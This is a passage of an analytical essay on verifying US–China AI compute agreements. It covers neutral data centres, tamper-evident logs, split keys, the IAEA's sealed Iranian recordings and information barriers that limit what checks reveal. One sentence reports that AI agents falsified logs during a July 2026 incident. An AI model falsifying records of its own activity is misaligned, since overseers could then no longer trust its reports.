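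Engineers have begun to build parts of this system. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo says it is preparing a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot is far smaller than a cluster of 10,000 chips. Amodo is a hardware company that works on such devices, so it has an interest in their success. Amodo also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes both its failures and its successes.

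### A data centre that neither side controls

The trusted computer in step 4 has to handle some of the inspected state's most valuable secrets. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both states would build, maintain and guard together. It would work roughly as follows:

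1. Equipment at the inspected state's site publishes fingerprints of the code, data and weights in use.
2. The inspected state sends encrypted copies of the chosen records to the neutral centre.
3. The centre checks that the copies match the fingerprints.
4. It runs agreed checks, which can include secret tests from the verifier, and releases only the results.

The fingerprints in the first step could come from the confidential computing features of existing chips or from new equipment in the network. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, because they rely on different hardware, so a flaw in one need not affect the other. In either case, both states would have to inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

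The centre could at least be small. The earlier example needed 1,000 chips, which would draw about 1.3 MW. If the two states treated all of a country's declared computing as one pool and drew 300 segments of the same size from it every month, those chips could check the whole country with a 95 per cent chance of finding fabricated records that covered 1 per cent of the work. (The sample would not expose an understated efficiency or a hidden site.)

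Its location would be harder to agree on. Harack and colleagues list this among the main political choices, because it affects how states judge the risk that one of them will leave the agreement. The obvious sites all have drawbacks:

| Location | Main advantage | Who could seize it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected state | Secret records stay in the country | The inspected state, along with the verifier's secret tests |
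| Verifier's territory | The inspected state can't shut it down | The verifier, along with its rival's models |
| One centre in each country, holding the rival's records | Each side risks retaliation if it seizes anything | Either state, if it values its rival's secrets more than its own |
| Third country | Neither rival controls the police or the power supply | The host government, perhaps under pressure from one side |

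A centre in a third country looks most likely to survive a suspension, since neither rival could close it by expelling the other's staff. But a small neutral state might not be able to resist an ultimatum from Washington or Beijing, and its own government would also be tempted to take the models. The designers could limit the damage from a theft by loading one segment at a time, erasing it afterwards and making the equipment destroy its keys if anyone broke in. A thief would then get little except hardware and encrypted disks, but the break-in would still stop the checks.

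Getting the records to the centre would be manageable. Each of the 300 segments needs two 6-terabyte checkpoints, or 3,600 terabytes in all, plus the training data for those segments. About 180 large disk drives could hold the checkpoints, and couriers could carry them over a border even if the network cables were cut. During a suspension, however, the inspected state has stopped exchanging data, and the centre cannot make it send the disks.

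### What stops working in a breakdown

| Stage | Repeating segments | Taps and power sensors | Finished zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain | Continues, but records arrive late | Keep working, with slow repairs | Remain valid |
| Suspension | Stops, unless the host still sends records | May keep recording, but nobody can check them for tampering | Remain valid |
| Disconnection | Possible only for records already delivered | Stop providing evidence | Remain valid, but only for the runs they cover |
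| Armed conflict | The centre may be seized or destroyed | Stop providing evidence | Remain valid, but are increasingly out of date |

A verifier that received a finished proof before a crisis can check it again during a war, on its own computer and without relying on the other state's goodwill. Xia and colleagues note that proofs based on fingerprints will probably resist future quantum computers, while many others use mathematics that such computers could break, so states that expect a long dispute should choose the proof system carefully. A proof received before a weakness became publicly known would remain good evidence, unless the state that produced it had already found the weakness.

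A state could go on producing proofs after disconnection, perhaps to show that it was still complying, but these would be less convincing than earlier ones. No independent device would confirm that they covered all of its computing, so the state could prove that ten runs were legal while secretly carrying out an illegal eleventh.

Random challenges also depend partly on the host. A public source of random numbers would keep working without any diplomatic contact, and both sides could calculate which segments it had selected, but the host would still have to supply them. If 1 per cent of its segments were false, a sample of 300 would include about three of them, and the host could claim that the disks holding those three had failed. The agreement would therefore need a rule for missing records, such as counting each one as a failed check unless the host could prove otherwise.

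Publishing fingerprints is the part of the system that a suspended state could most easily continue. It requires no visitors and reveals almost nothing, so a complying government would have little reason to stop. The fingerprints would let the verifier check the records later, if the host kept them and relations recovered, but would offer no reassurance at the time.

### A few years, and a list of problems

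Harack and colleagues forecast verification within a few years, partly because they expect quick progress with external devices. They believe engineers might design and install equipment such as network taps after as little as several months of focused work, while new security features in chips would take several years to spread. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also predicts that most of the necessary methods will need years of research.

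Governments could speed this up by paying for realistic trials. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the US government and industry set up shared test sites and build a fully verifiable data centre. It also called for research programmes at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, whose predecessor funded Vela Uniform, and at the National Science Foundation.

The optimistic timetable depends on solving several problems that Baker and colleagues and Harack and colleagues identify:

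- Software must be able to tell from network traffic whether a cluster did only the declared work.
- Verifiers need tests for code and data designed to deceive them when they repeat a segment, such as the invented data that lead to a secretly trained model.
- Analysts need reliable estimates of the speed and power use to expect from each job, so that a host can't hide computing behind false claims of inefficiency.
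- Engineers have to make taps, sensors and server enclosures that both sides can inspect and neither can secretly alter.
- The neutral data centre needs a design that keeps its contents safe from everyone, including the two governments that build it.
- Armed forces may want to keep their data centres in secret locations. Harack and colleagues suggest studying centres built in containers, which both sides could inspect before the owner moved them.

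Research groups in a single country could make progress on most of this list. But the two governments would have to inspect the equipment together, and they would need to finish installing it before a dispute gave either a reason to refuse.

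## Can sealed records be checked after relations recover?

A government that refuses to show its computing records during a dispute might agree to show them years later. If it made a cryptographic commitment to the records when it created them, the verifier can detect any later changes. A tamper-evident log does the same for records that keep growing, such as a data centre's list of jobs, power readings and chip deliveries.

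### One value for a million entries

The log uses a Merkle tree, the same structure used to combine the fingerprints of training checkpoints. If the log had only four entries, A, B, C and D, the host would combine the fingerprints of A and B, and those of C and D, then combine the two results into a single top value and publish it.

The host can prove years later that C was in the log by handing over C, the fingerprint of D and the joint fingerprint of A and B. The verifier repeats the calculation from C upwards, without seeing A, B or D, and checks that the result matches the published top value.

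Every doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one fingerprint to the proof. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries therefore needs 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. At one entry a minute, a log of that size covers almost two years. A similarly short proof can show that today's tree still contains all of last month's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record the digital certificates websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Google's engineers developed it after an intruder at a Dutch company issued false certificates in 2011, including one for Google. The logs now hold billions of certificates, and major browsers reject new ones that lack evidence of logging. Website owners can catch false certificates by searching the logs for any they did not request. Nobody outside the host state could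 search a sealed log of AI computing this way until the host opened it.

The verifier can keep the top values for as long as it likes. If the host publishes one a day, ten years of them are about 117 kilobytes, which a rival could print and lock in a safe. Storing them doesn't require the host's permission, electricity or staff. The host should publish each value widely, because otherwise it could give its rival one value and a neutral government another. Reports that AI agents falsified logs during an incident in July 2026 are a reason to keep a log out of reach of the systems whose activity it records.

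### A declaration that opens in stages

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a tree of this kind for talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of nuclear sites at the start, but North Korea could expect the list to be used for targeting if the talks failed. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the whole list at once and reveal it site by site.

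The design also covers places with no site. A grid divides the country into 151,200 points about a mile apart, each with a fixed place in the tree. Each point's entry either describes the site there or states that there is none. If the United States suspected a building, it would send the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove what it had declared for that point. If it had declared no site there, inspectors would visit.

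An AI agreement could use the same grid for data centres. If a satellite photographs a suspicious hall during a suspension, the verifier can check after relations recover whether the host had committed to that site before the picture was taken. The host can't add the hall to its old declaration retroactively.

Each entry can have several layers. In Philippe and colleagues' example, the outer layer describes a storage site and its location, and an inner one contains the number of warheads. The entry also includes a random number from the other side, which shows that the host prepared the entry after receiving that number. The publication date shows that the entry existed by then. If the other side sent a new number every day, the host would have about a day to invent a false entry, instead of years.

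Someone might break the fingerprint method during a long dispute. Researchers produced two different documents with the same fingerprint under an older standard, SHA-1, though experts had expected this for years. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several methods so that the result stays secure as long as one of them does. Each government could contribute a method it trusts. If doubts about a method arose later, the host could publish new fingerprints of the same records with a stronger one, even during a suspension. This would only help if the host did so before anyone had broken the old method.

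### Who should keep the records?

The fingerprints can't replace the records, so somebody has to keep the records safe too. In an appendix on storing sensitive data, Baker and colleagues consider having the party that must demonstrate its compliance store the data. They suggest keeping it encrypted in a physically secure building, or letting large customers keep their own logs and submit them on request. The verifier could also choose a small random sample of fingerprints and have only the matching data stored, without seeing that data.

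Baker and colleagues suggest keeping users' data only briefly, perhaps for days, to protect privacy. This conflicts with delayed checking, because a verifier that expects to lose access would want the host to keep at least a sample for years. The cost of longer storage is not a serious obstacle. They estimate that storing a month's data would add on the order of 0.01 per cent to the cost of running the model, and their figures imply about 2 per cent for ten years. At the price they use, $90 for a 2-terabyte drive, the drives for all 10,000 checkpoints of the example training run would cost $2.7 million, compared with about $300 million for the 10,000 chips.

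The choice of custodian is mainly a choice about whom to trust:

| Who keeps the records | Who could withhold or destroy them | Who could read them too early |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected state, under seals | The inspected state, or anyone who attacks the building | No foreign government, unless it steals them |
| Neutral state | Its government | Its government, perhaps under pressure from the verifier |
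| International body | The country where it has its archive | Its staff, including any spies among them |
| Several states, with encrypted copies and a split key | Enough keyholders acting together | Enough keyholders acting together |

Keeping the sealed records at home is the easiest option for a host state to accept. An international body could instead store them abroad before a dispute begins, so that the host could not withhold them. But other members of that body might block a member state's request to open them.

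Splitting the key reduces the need to trust any one custodian. The cryptographer Adi Shamir devised the method, which a straight line can illustrate. Suppose the key is the number 7. The host picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives three parties one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two parties can combine their points to draw the line and read off the key. A party with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. With a curve of the form y = 7 + ax + bx², recovering the key takes three points. Real systems use very large numbers and calculate with remainders.

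If the two rivals and three neutral governments each held one share, as in the licensing example, a threshold of three would let the verifier open the records with the help of two neutral governments. The host would probably ask for a threshold of four, so that it could block an opening with the support of one neutral government. A threshold of five would give the host a veto, so the records would be no easier to open than if they had stayed in the host's country.

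The host also has a good reason to refuse to send encrypted copies abroad, because every foreign copy becomes readable if someone breaks the cipher in ten years. A published fingerprint carries much less risk, since 32 bytes can't contain thousands of terabytes of records. The most acceptable arrangement may therefore be to send only fingerprints abroad and keep the records at home, but this leaves the host free to destroy the records.

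### The Iranian recordings

Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried storing sealed records in Iran in 2021. A 2015 agreement had limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief and given the agency extra cameras and sensors. The United States left the agreement in 2018. In December 2020 Iran's parliament ordered the government to stop the additional inspections unless the United States lifted its sanctions by 23 February 2021, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

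Two days before the deadline, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, reached a compromise in Tehran. The equipment would keep recording for up to three months, but the recordings would stay in Iran. *IAEA says talks with Iran continue as monitoring deal set to expire* (Murphy, 2021) reports that the agency compared this arrangement to a black box. Iran would hand over the recordings only after the United States had lifted its sanctions. *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, June 2022) explains that the agency hoped to use the recordings to recover continuity of knowledge if Iran returned to the 2015 agreement.

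The arrangement lasted much longer than three months. Iran let inspectors service most of the equipment every three months. From September 2021, the inspectors replaced the storage media, which stayed in Iran under both IAEA and Iranian seals.

The first loss came in June 2021, when an attack that Iran blamed on Israel damaged a workshop at Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran removed the agency's four cameras and showed them to inspectors in September. One had been destroyed, and its recording unit and storage medium were missing, according to Bloomberg (2021). Iran maintained that the attack had destroyed the storage medium, but Grossi doubted it, Business Recorder reported that December. Inspectors installed new cameras later that month but couldn't be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime.

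The agency could not use even intact recordings while they stayed sealed. When Iran moved production of centrifuge parts to Isfahan in early 2022, the agency had cameras there but could not confirm whether production had begun, according to International Crisis Group.

On 8 June 2022 Iran told the agency to remove the extra equipment. Over the next three days inspectors took down 27 cameras and two instruments that measured uranium enrichment and heavy water production. They left the equipment and recordings under seal at the sites. Grossi said about forty other cameras stayed in operation (Los Angeles Times, *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says*, 2022).

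In June the IAEA thought the old recordings might be enough to check Iran's declarations if the cameras were back within three to four weeks. By September the cameras had been gone for more than twelve weeks, and the agency expected "considerable challenges" in confirming the number of centrifuges and the stock of heavy water, even if Iran supplied every record and all the recordings proved complete and accurate. The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) adds that inspectors would have had about a year and a half of video to review.

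In 2023 Iran allowed new cameras in the Isfahan workshops, but again kept the recordings. That September the IAEA concluded that it could not re-establish continuity of knowledge and would have to take a new inventory of centrifuges and their parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. In May 2025 the IAEA said that the lost continuity could not be restored.

The agency had reported no handover of the recordings by then, so it apparently recovered none of them. Some may no longer exist. In June 2022 inspectors sealed recordings at the Tehran Research Centre and at two workshops in Isfahan. According to the IAEA, Israeli and American attacks in June 2025 hit a building at the Tehran centre and a workshop in Isfahan. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reports that the agency still could not carry out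 its duties in Iran a year after the attacks.

Until the attacks, the agency knew far more about Iran's enriched uranium than about its centrifuges, because inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants under an older agreement and could measure most of the uranium there. These measurements were more useful than sealed recordings of the workshops because the agency got the results immediately.

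### What fingerprints could not have fixed

If the agency had held daily fingerprints from each camera in Vienna, inspectors could have quickly confirmed that nobody had edited the recordings, and numbered entries would have shown any gaps. But the fingerprints would not have forced Iran to hand anything over. They also could not have replaced the lost recording from Karaj, though an encrypted copy at another site might have.

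The longest gap began when the cameras came down, because after that there were few new records to seal. A gap in an AI agreement could matter just as quickly. If up to 20,000 undeclared chips could enter the country each month, as in the earlier inventory example, a gap of three to four weeks could let in about 14,000 to 18,000, more than the 10,000 needed for the training run.

Inspectors also can't tell from a log whether its entries were true when the host made them. An operator could record a training job as inference, or show a camera old pictures. Even a perfect log of every declared data centre would contain nothing about undeclared ones.

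False entries are still risky for the host, because it has to commit to them without knowing what evidence the verifier has or will obtain. Suppose the log records a hall as idle on a night when a thermal satellite found it hot. The host can't correct that entry, and an official who defects ten years later may bring documents that contradict other entries. Seismologists used old evidence in this way when they checked the Soviet test yields published in 1989 against NORSAR's recordings.

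Destroyed records are harder to deal with. The dispute over Karaj shows a danger in counting every missing record as a failed check. If a foreign attack did destroy the recording, the host would fail the check through no fault of its own, and a verifier could manufacture a violation by having an ally bomb an archive. Keeping copies in several places would help. If each of three copies had an independent 5 per cent chance of being lost by accident, the chance of losing all three would be 1 in 8,000, so a host that blamed an accident would be hard to believe. In a war the losses would not be independent, so a claim to have lost all three would be more plausible.

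### What a late check can still achieve

Opening the records after five years can't undo a prohibited training run. It may still discourage one, if the government expects the records to be opened and cares about the consequences. Let G be what it gains by cheating, L what it loses if exposed, r the probability that the records are eventually opened and d the probability that they then reveal the violation. Cheating does not pay if

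r × d × L > G.

Suppose the loss from exposure would be three times the gain from cheating, and the records, if opened, would reveal a violation 70 per cent of the time. The threat deters cheating if the chance that the records will be opened is above about 48 per cent. But governments tend to care less about distant losses. If this one weighs a loss in five years half as heavily as a loss today, that chance must exceed 95 per cent. Delayed checking is therefore a weak deterrent against leaders who expect permanent hostility, or who expect to gain so much from the run that exposure won't matter.

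The host can also lower r by prolonging the dispute or destroying the records. The release of Iran's recordings depended on a large political settlement that never came. A fixed opening date would be better, particularly if neutral keyholders could open copies abroad without the host's help. A host that kept all the records at home could still ignore the date, but doing so would break a specific promise.

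Sealed records are probably more useful for rebuilding trust between states that did comply. Returning inspectors can count the chips, but without the records they have little evidence of what the chips did in the meantime. The records let them check a random sample of entries, as they would with the segments of a training run, although they would need other evidence to recognise a false entry. The proofs that 300 entries belong to the log would take up less than 200 kilobytes.

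The records would reduce doubt but not remove it. If a returning verifier thought there was a 40 per cent chance that its rival had cheated, and the records had a 70 per cent chance of revealing any cheating, finding nothing would lower its estimate to about 17 per cent. Most of the remaining doubt would be about hidden sites and false entries that no other evidence contradicted.

The two governments could open the sealed records in stages. Philippe and colleagues suggest matching each disclosure to a concession from the other side, which would suit rivals who had only just resumed talks. The verifier would learn most by choosing entries at random, but the host would probably prefer to start with its least sensitive sites, where it is also least likely to have hidden anything.

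## What would verification reveal to an enemy, and can that be prevented?

A government that has kept an agreement may still refuse to open its records, because the evidence of its compliance could also help an enemy to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict is the main obstacle to arms control. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals would both gain from a deal that spared them the cost.
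2. The deal will hold only if a state that cheats is likely enough to be caught.
3. If the verifier can catch cheating from outside, the deal needs no inspections.
4. If it can't, the inspected state has to give access. Inspectors then see more than the banned weapons, and what they learn may help the verifier in a war or an arms race.
5. If the access needed for step 2 reveals so much that the verifier would rather exploit it than keep the deal, the inspected state refuses, and there is no deal.

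Their model puts a number on step 2. Without the discount that it applies to future gains, secret cheating does not pay if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose a secret attempt to arm has a cost (k) of 1 and a 10 per cent chance of success in one period (λ), and the cheat loses 5 (S) if the deal collapses. If the gain from success (G) is 20, the verifier needs to detect only 11 per cent of attempts that have not yet succeeded (τ) to deter cheating. If G is 40, it needs to detect 56 per cent.

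Suppose satellites alone would detect 30 per cent, and the verifier values the deal at 10 and an attack at 6. If each further 10 points of detection raise the value of an attack by 1, the inspected state can safely allow up to 70 per cent, and a deal is possible. If they raise it by 2, the limit is 50 per cent, and no level of access satisfies both sides. When access has no military side effects, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the inspected state can admit as many inspectors as the verifier wants.

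The model assumes that a state that has armed successfully will reveal its new strength to use it in bargaining. A state that had secretly trained a powerful AI system might keep it hidden, and the verifier would then need a higher detection rate.

The limits on warships between the world wars fit step 3. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so the naval powers could watch each other without inspections. Britain opposed inspections of its other forces, partly to hide weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know.

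Coe and Vaynman's cases come from very different periods, but there are too few to establish how often fear of espionage was decisive. Vaynman's 2026 book gives domestic politics a larger role, describing how a change of leader or social unrest can create enough uncertainty for rivals to take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

### Silos and fermenters

How much access a verifier needs depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* examines technologies with both civilian and military uses. The two properties that matter most are how easily an observer can tell the uses apart and how deeply the technology is built into ordinary industry. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

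AI computing falls between the two, as Daley points out in a 2026 article for War on the Rocks. A large data centre is as easy to spot as a silo, but its chips may serve commercial customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Enough access to learn what the chips are doing would therefore also expose secrets.

### Spies among the inspectors

In the 1990s UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons while the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The places inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam to open. He lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes was also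 responsible for his personal security.

Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. In captured recordings of private meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. These recordings are better evidence than a public complaint because the speakers were not trying to persuade foreigners. The inspectors worked for the United Nations, but having a neutral employer did not keep one side's spies out.

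Iran fears that inspectors' findings could guide further attacks on it. In November 2026 it told the IAEA that talks about resuming inspections could not proceed while the United States was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites, according to Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The United States had just offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran asked the agency to ensure that the information it held was not "disclosed, misused or exploited". Iran also suggested that the reward might lead inspectors to spy for Washington, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports.

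Grossi, the agency's head, replied on 12 November that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. Al-Manar's *AIEA : contenu de 8 lettres et réponses échangées entre Téhéran et Grossi* (2026) gives a longer account of the letters, though its selection may be partial because the channel belongs to Iran's ally Hezbollah. In that account, Grossi also said that he would keep reporting to the agency's board of governors. The two promises are hard to reconcile because the agency has to share its conclusions with governments that Iran regards as enemies. The day after Grossi's letter, the agency circulated a restricted report on Iran to its member states, and journalists from two news agencies saw it.

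Attacks on Iran followed IAEA findings in both June 2025 and February 2026. This makes the fear that inspections will expose targets understandable, but it does not show that the attackers got their targets from inspectors, since Israel and the United States have their own satellites and spies. Coe and Vaynman think the same danger shaped the 2015 nuclear agreement. The agreement provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Easy access to the bases could have given the United States useful targets.

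### What data-centre checks could give away

The checks proposed for AI would expose several kinds of secret at once:

| Check | What the verifier needs to know | What it might also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and tracing cables | Whether the inventory is complete | How much computing the state could mobilise in a crisis, and where the bottlenecks are |
| Reading power and activity meters | Whether chips were idle | When equipment fails, and how long repairs take |
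| Examining job records | Whether any run was over the limit | Which sites do military or intelligence work, and how often a laboratory starts experiments |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the declared calculations took place | The model's weights, the training data and the developer's methods |
| Walking through the building | Whether there are hidden halls | Where an attacker could do the most damage |

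Model weights pose a special problem because someone who copies them has a working model, whereas an inspector who sees a missile can't take home a working missile. At two bytes each, 500 billion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Seemingly harmless outages could matter as much in a crisis as empty storehouses did for the Admiralty. A rival that knew a country's largest data centres broke down every few weeks and took days to restart might decide it was a good time to race ahead.

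### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

An information barrier examines something secret and releases only an agreed answer. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors used this idea at the Soviet factory whose gates they watched. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing details of permitted ones. The United States had earlier proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but concluded it could not accept them on its own territory.

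Nuclear warheads are a harder case, because the radiation they give off can reveal their design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. The plan was for the IAEA to confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from dismantled weapons. Detectors would measure each container, and a computer inside a shielded enclosure would check a few attributes, such as whether it held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Inspectors would see only a green or red light for each attribute. Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the three parties never put the system into use.

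A box containing the right amount and type of plutonium would pass these tests even if the plutonium had never been part of a weapon. A template comparison is stricter. The equipment first measures a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, then checks whether other items produce the same pattern of radiation. But the stored pattern is a weapons secret, and the inspectors need some reason to believe the first warhead is genuine. They could, for example, pick it at random from the warheads on deployed missiles.

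In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a comparison in which nobody records the secret pattern at all. It uses detectors without electronics, in which neutrons leave bubbles that an inspector can count. The protocol has five steps:

1. The two sides agree on a total, N, that every detector should show at the end.
2. The host privately works out how many neutrons would reach each detector through a genuine warhead. It preloads the detector with enough bubbles to make up the difference, and prepares at least two identical sets.
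3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item under test.
4. A neutron source irradiates both objects.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the item matches the reference, every detector shows about N.

Suppose N is 1,000. Behind a thick part of the warhead, 300 neutrons get through, so the host preloads 700 bubbles. Behind a thin part, 800 get through, so it preloads 200. Both detectors end at about 1,000, so the inspector can't tell which part was thick. If a fake lets 500 neutrons through the thick part, that detector ends at 1,200. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is only about 32, so the extra 200 is obvious. The host also varies the preloads randomly, so that the scatter in the totals doesn't reveal the design.

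A dishonest host could preload one set to suit the fake. This would work only if the inspector put that set behind the fake and the honest set behind the reference, which happens half the time. The chance of getting away with it in all ten of ten independent rounds is 1 in 1,024.

The original proposal relied on computer simulations. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston tried the method on arrangements of metal cubes. The result supports the physics, but the experiment was far from a test on real warheads between hostile governments. The method also works only while an inspector is present to make the random choice.

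### One machine, two suspicious governments

With an ordinary information barrier, both sides have to trust the same machine. The host worries that it will store or transmit secrets, and the inspector worries that it will show a green light no matter what it measures. Each can examine the machine beforehand, but whoever was last alone with it could have altered it. Once the machine has measured a warhead, the host will not let the inspector take it away to examine it again.

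One remedy is for the host to build ten copies. The inspector picks one at random to use and takes the other nine apart. If the host has altered a single copy, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the inspector picks it for use and finds nothing wrong with the rest. If the host has altered more than one, the inspector is certain to take at least one of them apart. This works only if the inspector can recognise an alteration, so Moritz Kütt and Glaser built a warhead-checking device around a processor designed in 1975. Its circuits are simple enough to examine, and nobody could have sabotaged the old chips with this use in mind.

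AI verification can't use such a simple machine, because repeating part of a large training run takes modern chips with billions of transistors. The dispute over Nvidia's H20 gives some idea of the suspicion this would cause. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to comply with American export controls. On 31 July 2025, weeks after Washington allowed sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to report their location, and claims that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely.

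Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied this in August, writing that the company's chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have any. But the press reported the same month that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to pause work on it. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

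China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the security complaint may have been partly a pretext. Even so, Nvidia had no quick way to disprove it, because showing that a chip has no hidden function would require a kind of scan that researchers have yet to develop. The proposals for location reporting, which their supporters see as a light form of verification, had become grounds for suspicion.

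### A sealed computer for training runs

An information barrier for AI would be a sealed computer that says only whether a training run kept to its limit. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose is a large version of this. A smaller one at the host's site could work in this way:

1. The two governments fix the question in advance, for example whether the run used less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.
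2. The host sends the run's records into the computer through a link that carries data in one direction only.
3. The computer checks the records against the fingerprints that the host published during the run, repeats a random sample of the work and adds up the operations.
4. At a fixed time it produces a short message with the date, the number of the run, and yes or no.
5. The host reads the message, confirms that it contains nothing else and passes it on. The computer erases its working data.

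Repeating the calculations in a sealed computer resembles the Trilateral Initiative's attribute tests more than a template comparison, because there is no standard lawful training run for others to match. It also lacks the best feature of the 2014 protocol, in which preloaded bubbles hide the secret before anyone makes a measurement. The sealed computer has to hold the weights in readable form to repeat the calculations. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this, but they still take far too much computing for a full training run.

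If the computer wrongly returned "no" for a run that had stayed within the limit, the host could clear itself only by opening its secret records, and the verifier would be suspicious if it refused. With 20 checks a week and one false "no" per thousand, this would happen about once a year. The two sides would need to agree on a second check, such as repeating the first on a machine of a different design.

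### What many small answers add up to

A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information. At one answer a day, leaking the eight trillion bits of a one-terabyte model would take more than 20 billion years. But some valuable secrets are very short, such as which silo in the Minuteman field held a missile.

How much the answers reveal depends mainly on who chooses the questions. Suppose a secret run used between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. If the verifier could ask whether the run was above any figure it chose, each question would let it halve the range on a logarithmic scale, and seven questions would give the size of the run to within about 10 per cent. If it could ask only whether the run was below the agreed limit, repeating the question would reveal nothing more.

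Expected answers also carry little information. If "yes" has a probability of 99 per cent, an answer contains on average

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 binary digits.

A year of daily answers then comes to about 30 digits instead of the maximum of 365, and most of those 30 are about what the host agreed to reveal.

Totals are riskier than yes-or-no answers. If the verifier received the total operations for 20 sites one day and for only 19 of them the next, it could subtract to estimate the work of the missing site, which might be a military one. The agreement would therefore have to fix which sites are grouped together, as well as which questions the verifier can ask.

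The timing of an answer can also leak information. A computer rigged to leak secrets could hide about ten bits in each reply by choosing which millisecond of a one-second window to send it in. The host can prevent this by releasing answers on a fixed schedule. The host also needs the same protection against messages hidden in digital signatures as the host of a seismic station.

### Better analysis of the same data

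Daley mainly argues that progress on one part of AI verification can make another part worse. Analysts can use the software that detects a prohibited run to draw conclusions from data that looked harmless when the host released it. For example, a series of summary reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Analysts can learn more by comparing the reports with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and published papers. The host also has to consider what analysts will find when they use future software on data the verifier has stored.

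For example, suppose the sealed computer sends a report whenever a large run ends. From two years of reports, though not from any single one, a rival could learn that the laboratory usually releases a model four months after a report. It could then predict the next release. If a report arrives and no release follows, the rival may suspect that the armed forces have the model.

A government that limits the data it shares to protect secrets leaves its rival less certain of its compliance, and opponents of the agreement in the rival country can use that uncertainty to demand more access.

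Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability", which builds on Vaynman's idea that states need demonstrable control over the information that monitoring collects. The system should keep the claim about compliance separate from all other information. The inspected state should also be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on, because inspectors' promises to ignore what they should not see are not enough. Daley accepts that nobody yet knows whether this would work for AI computing against a hostile government.

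Narrow answers limit the problem, because software can't extract more from a message than the message contains. In the example, the computer could report every Friday, even when no run had ended, whether all runs in the country had kept to the limit. The dates of the reports would then reveal nothing. Daley's warning therefore applies much more strongly to continuous power readings and job records than to a weekly "yes". But a verifier that receives only the weekly answer has no other data that could show something is wrong. The host also can't check whether the verifier has deleted old reports, so it should treat everything it sends as permanent.

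### When nobody can open the box

During a suspension, an information barrier at the host's site protects the host's secrets better than it assures the verifier. The host can inspect every outgoing message and cut the cable if it suspects a leak, so it risks little by leaving the machine on. But the verifier can no longer examine the machine, and the host's engineers can work on it undisturbed.

Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 3 per cent chance each month that a cheating host gains control of the machine. After 20 months, the length of the break in the US-China maritime talks, the chance that a cheating host has gained control is 46 per cent. With the same detection rate and starting suspicion as in the example of stolen chip keys, an unbroken record of "yes" then lowers the verifier's suspicion only from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent.

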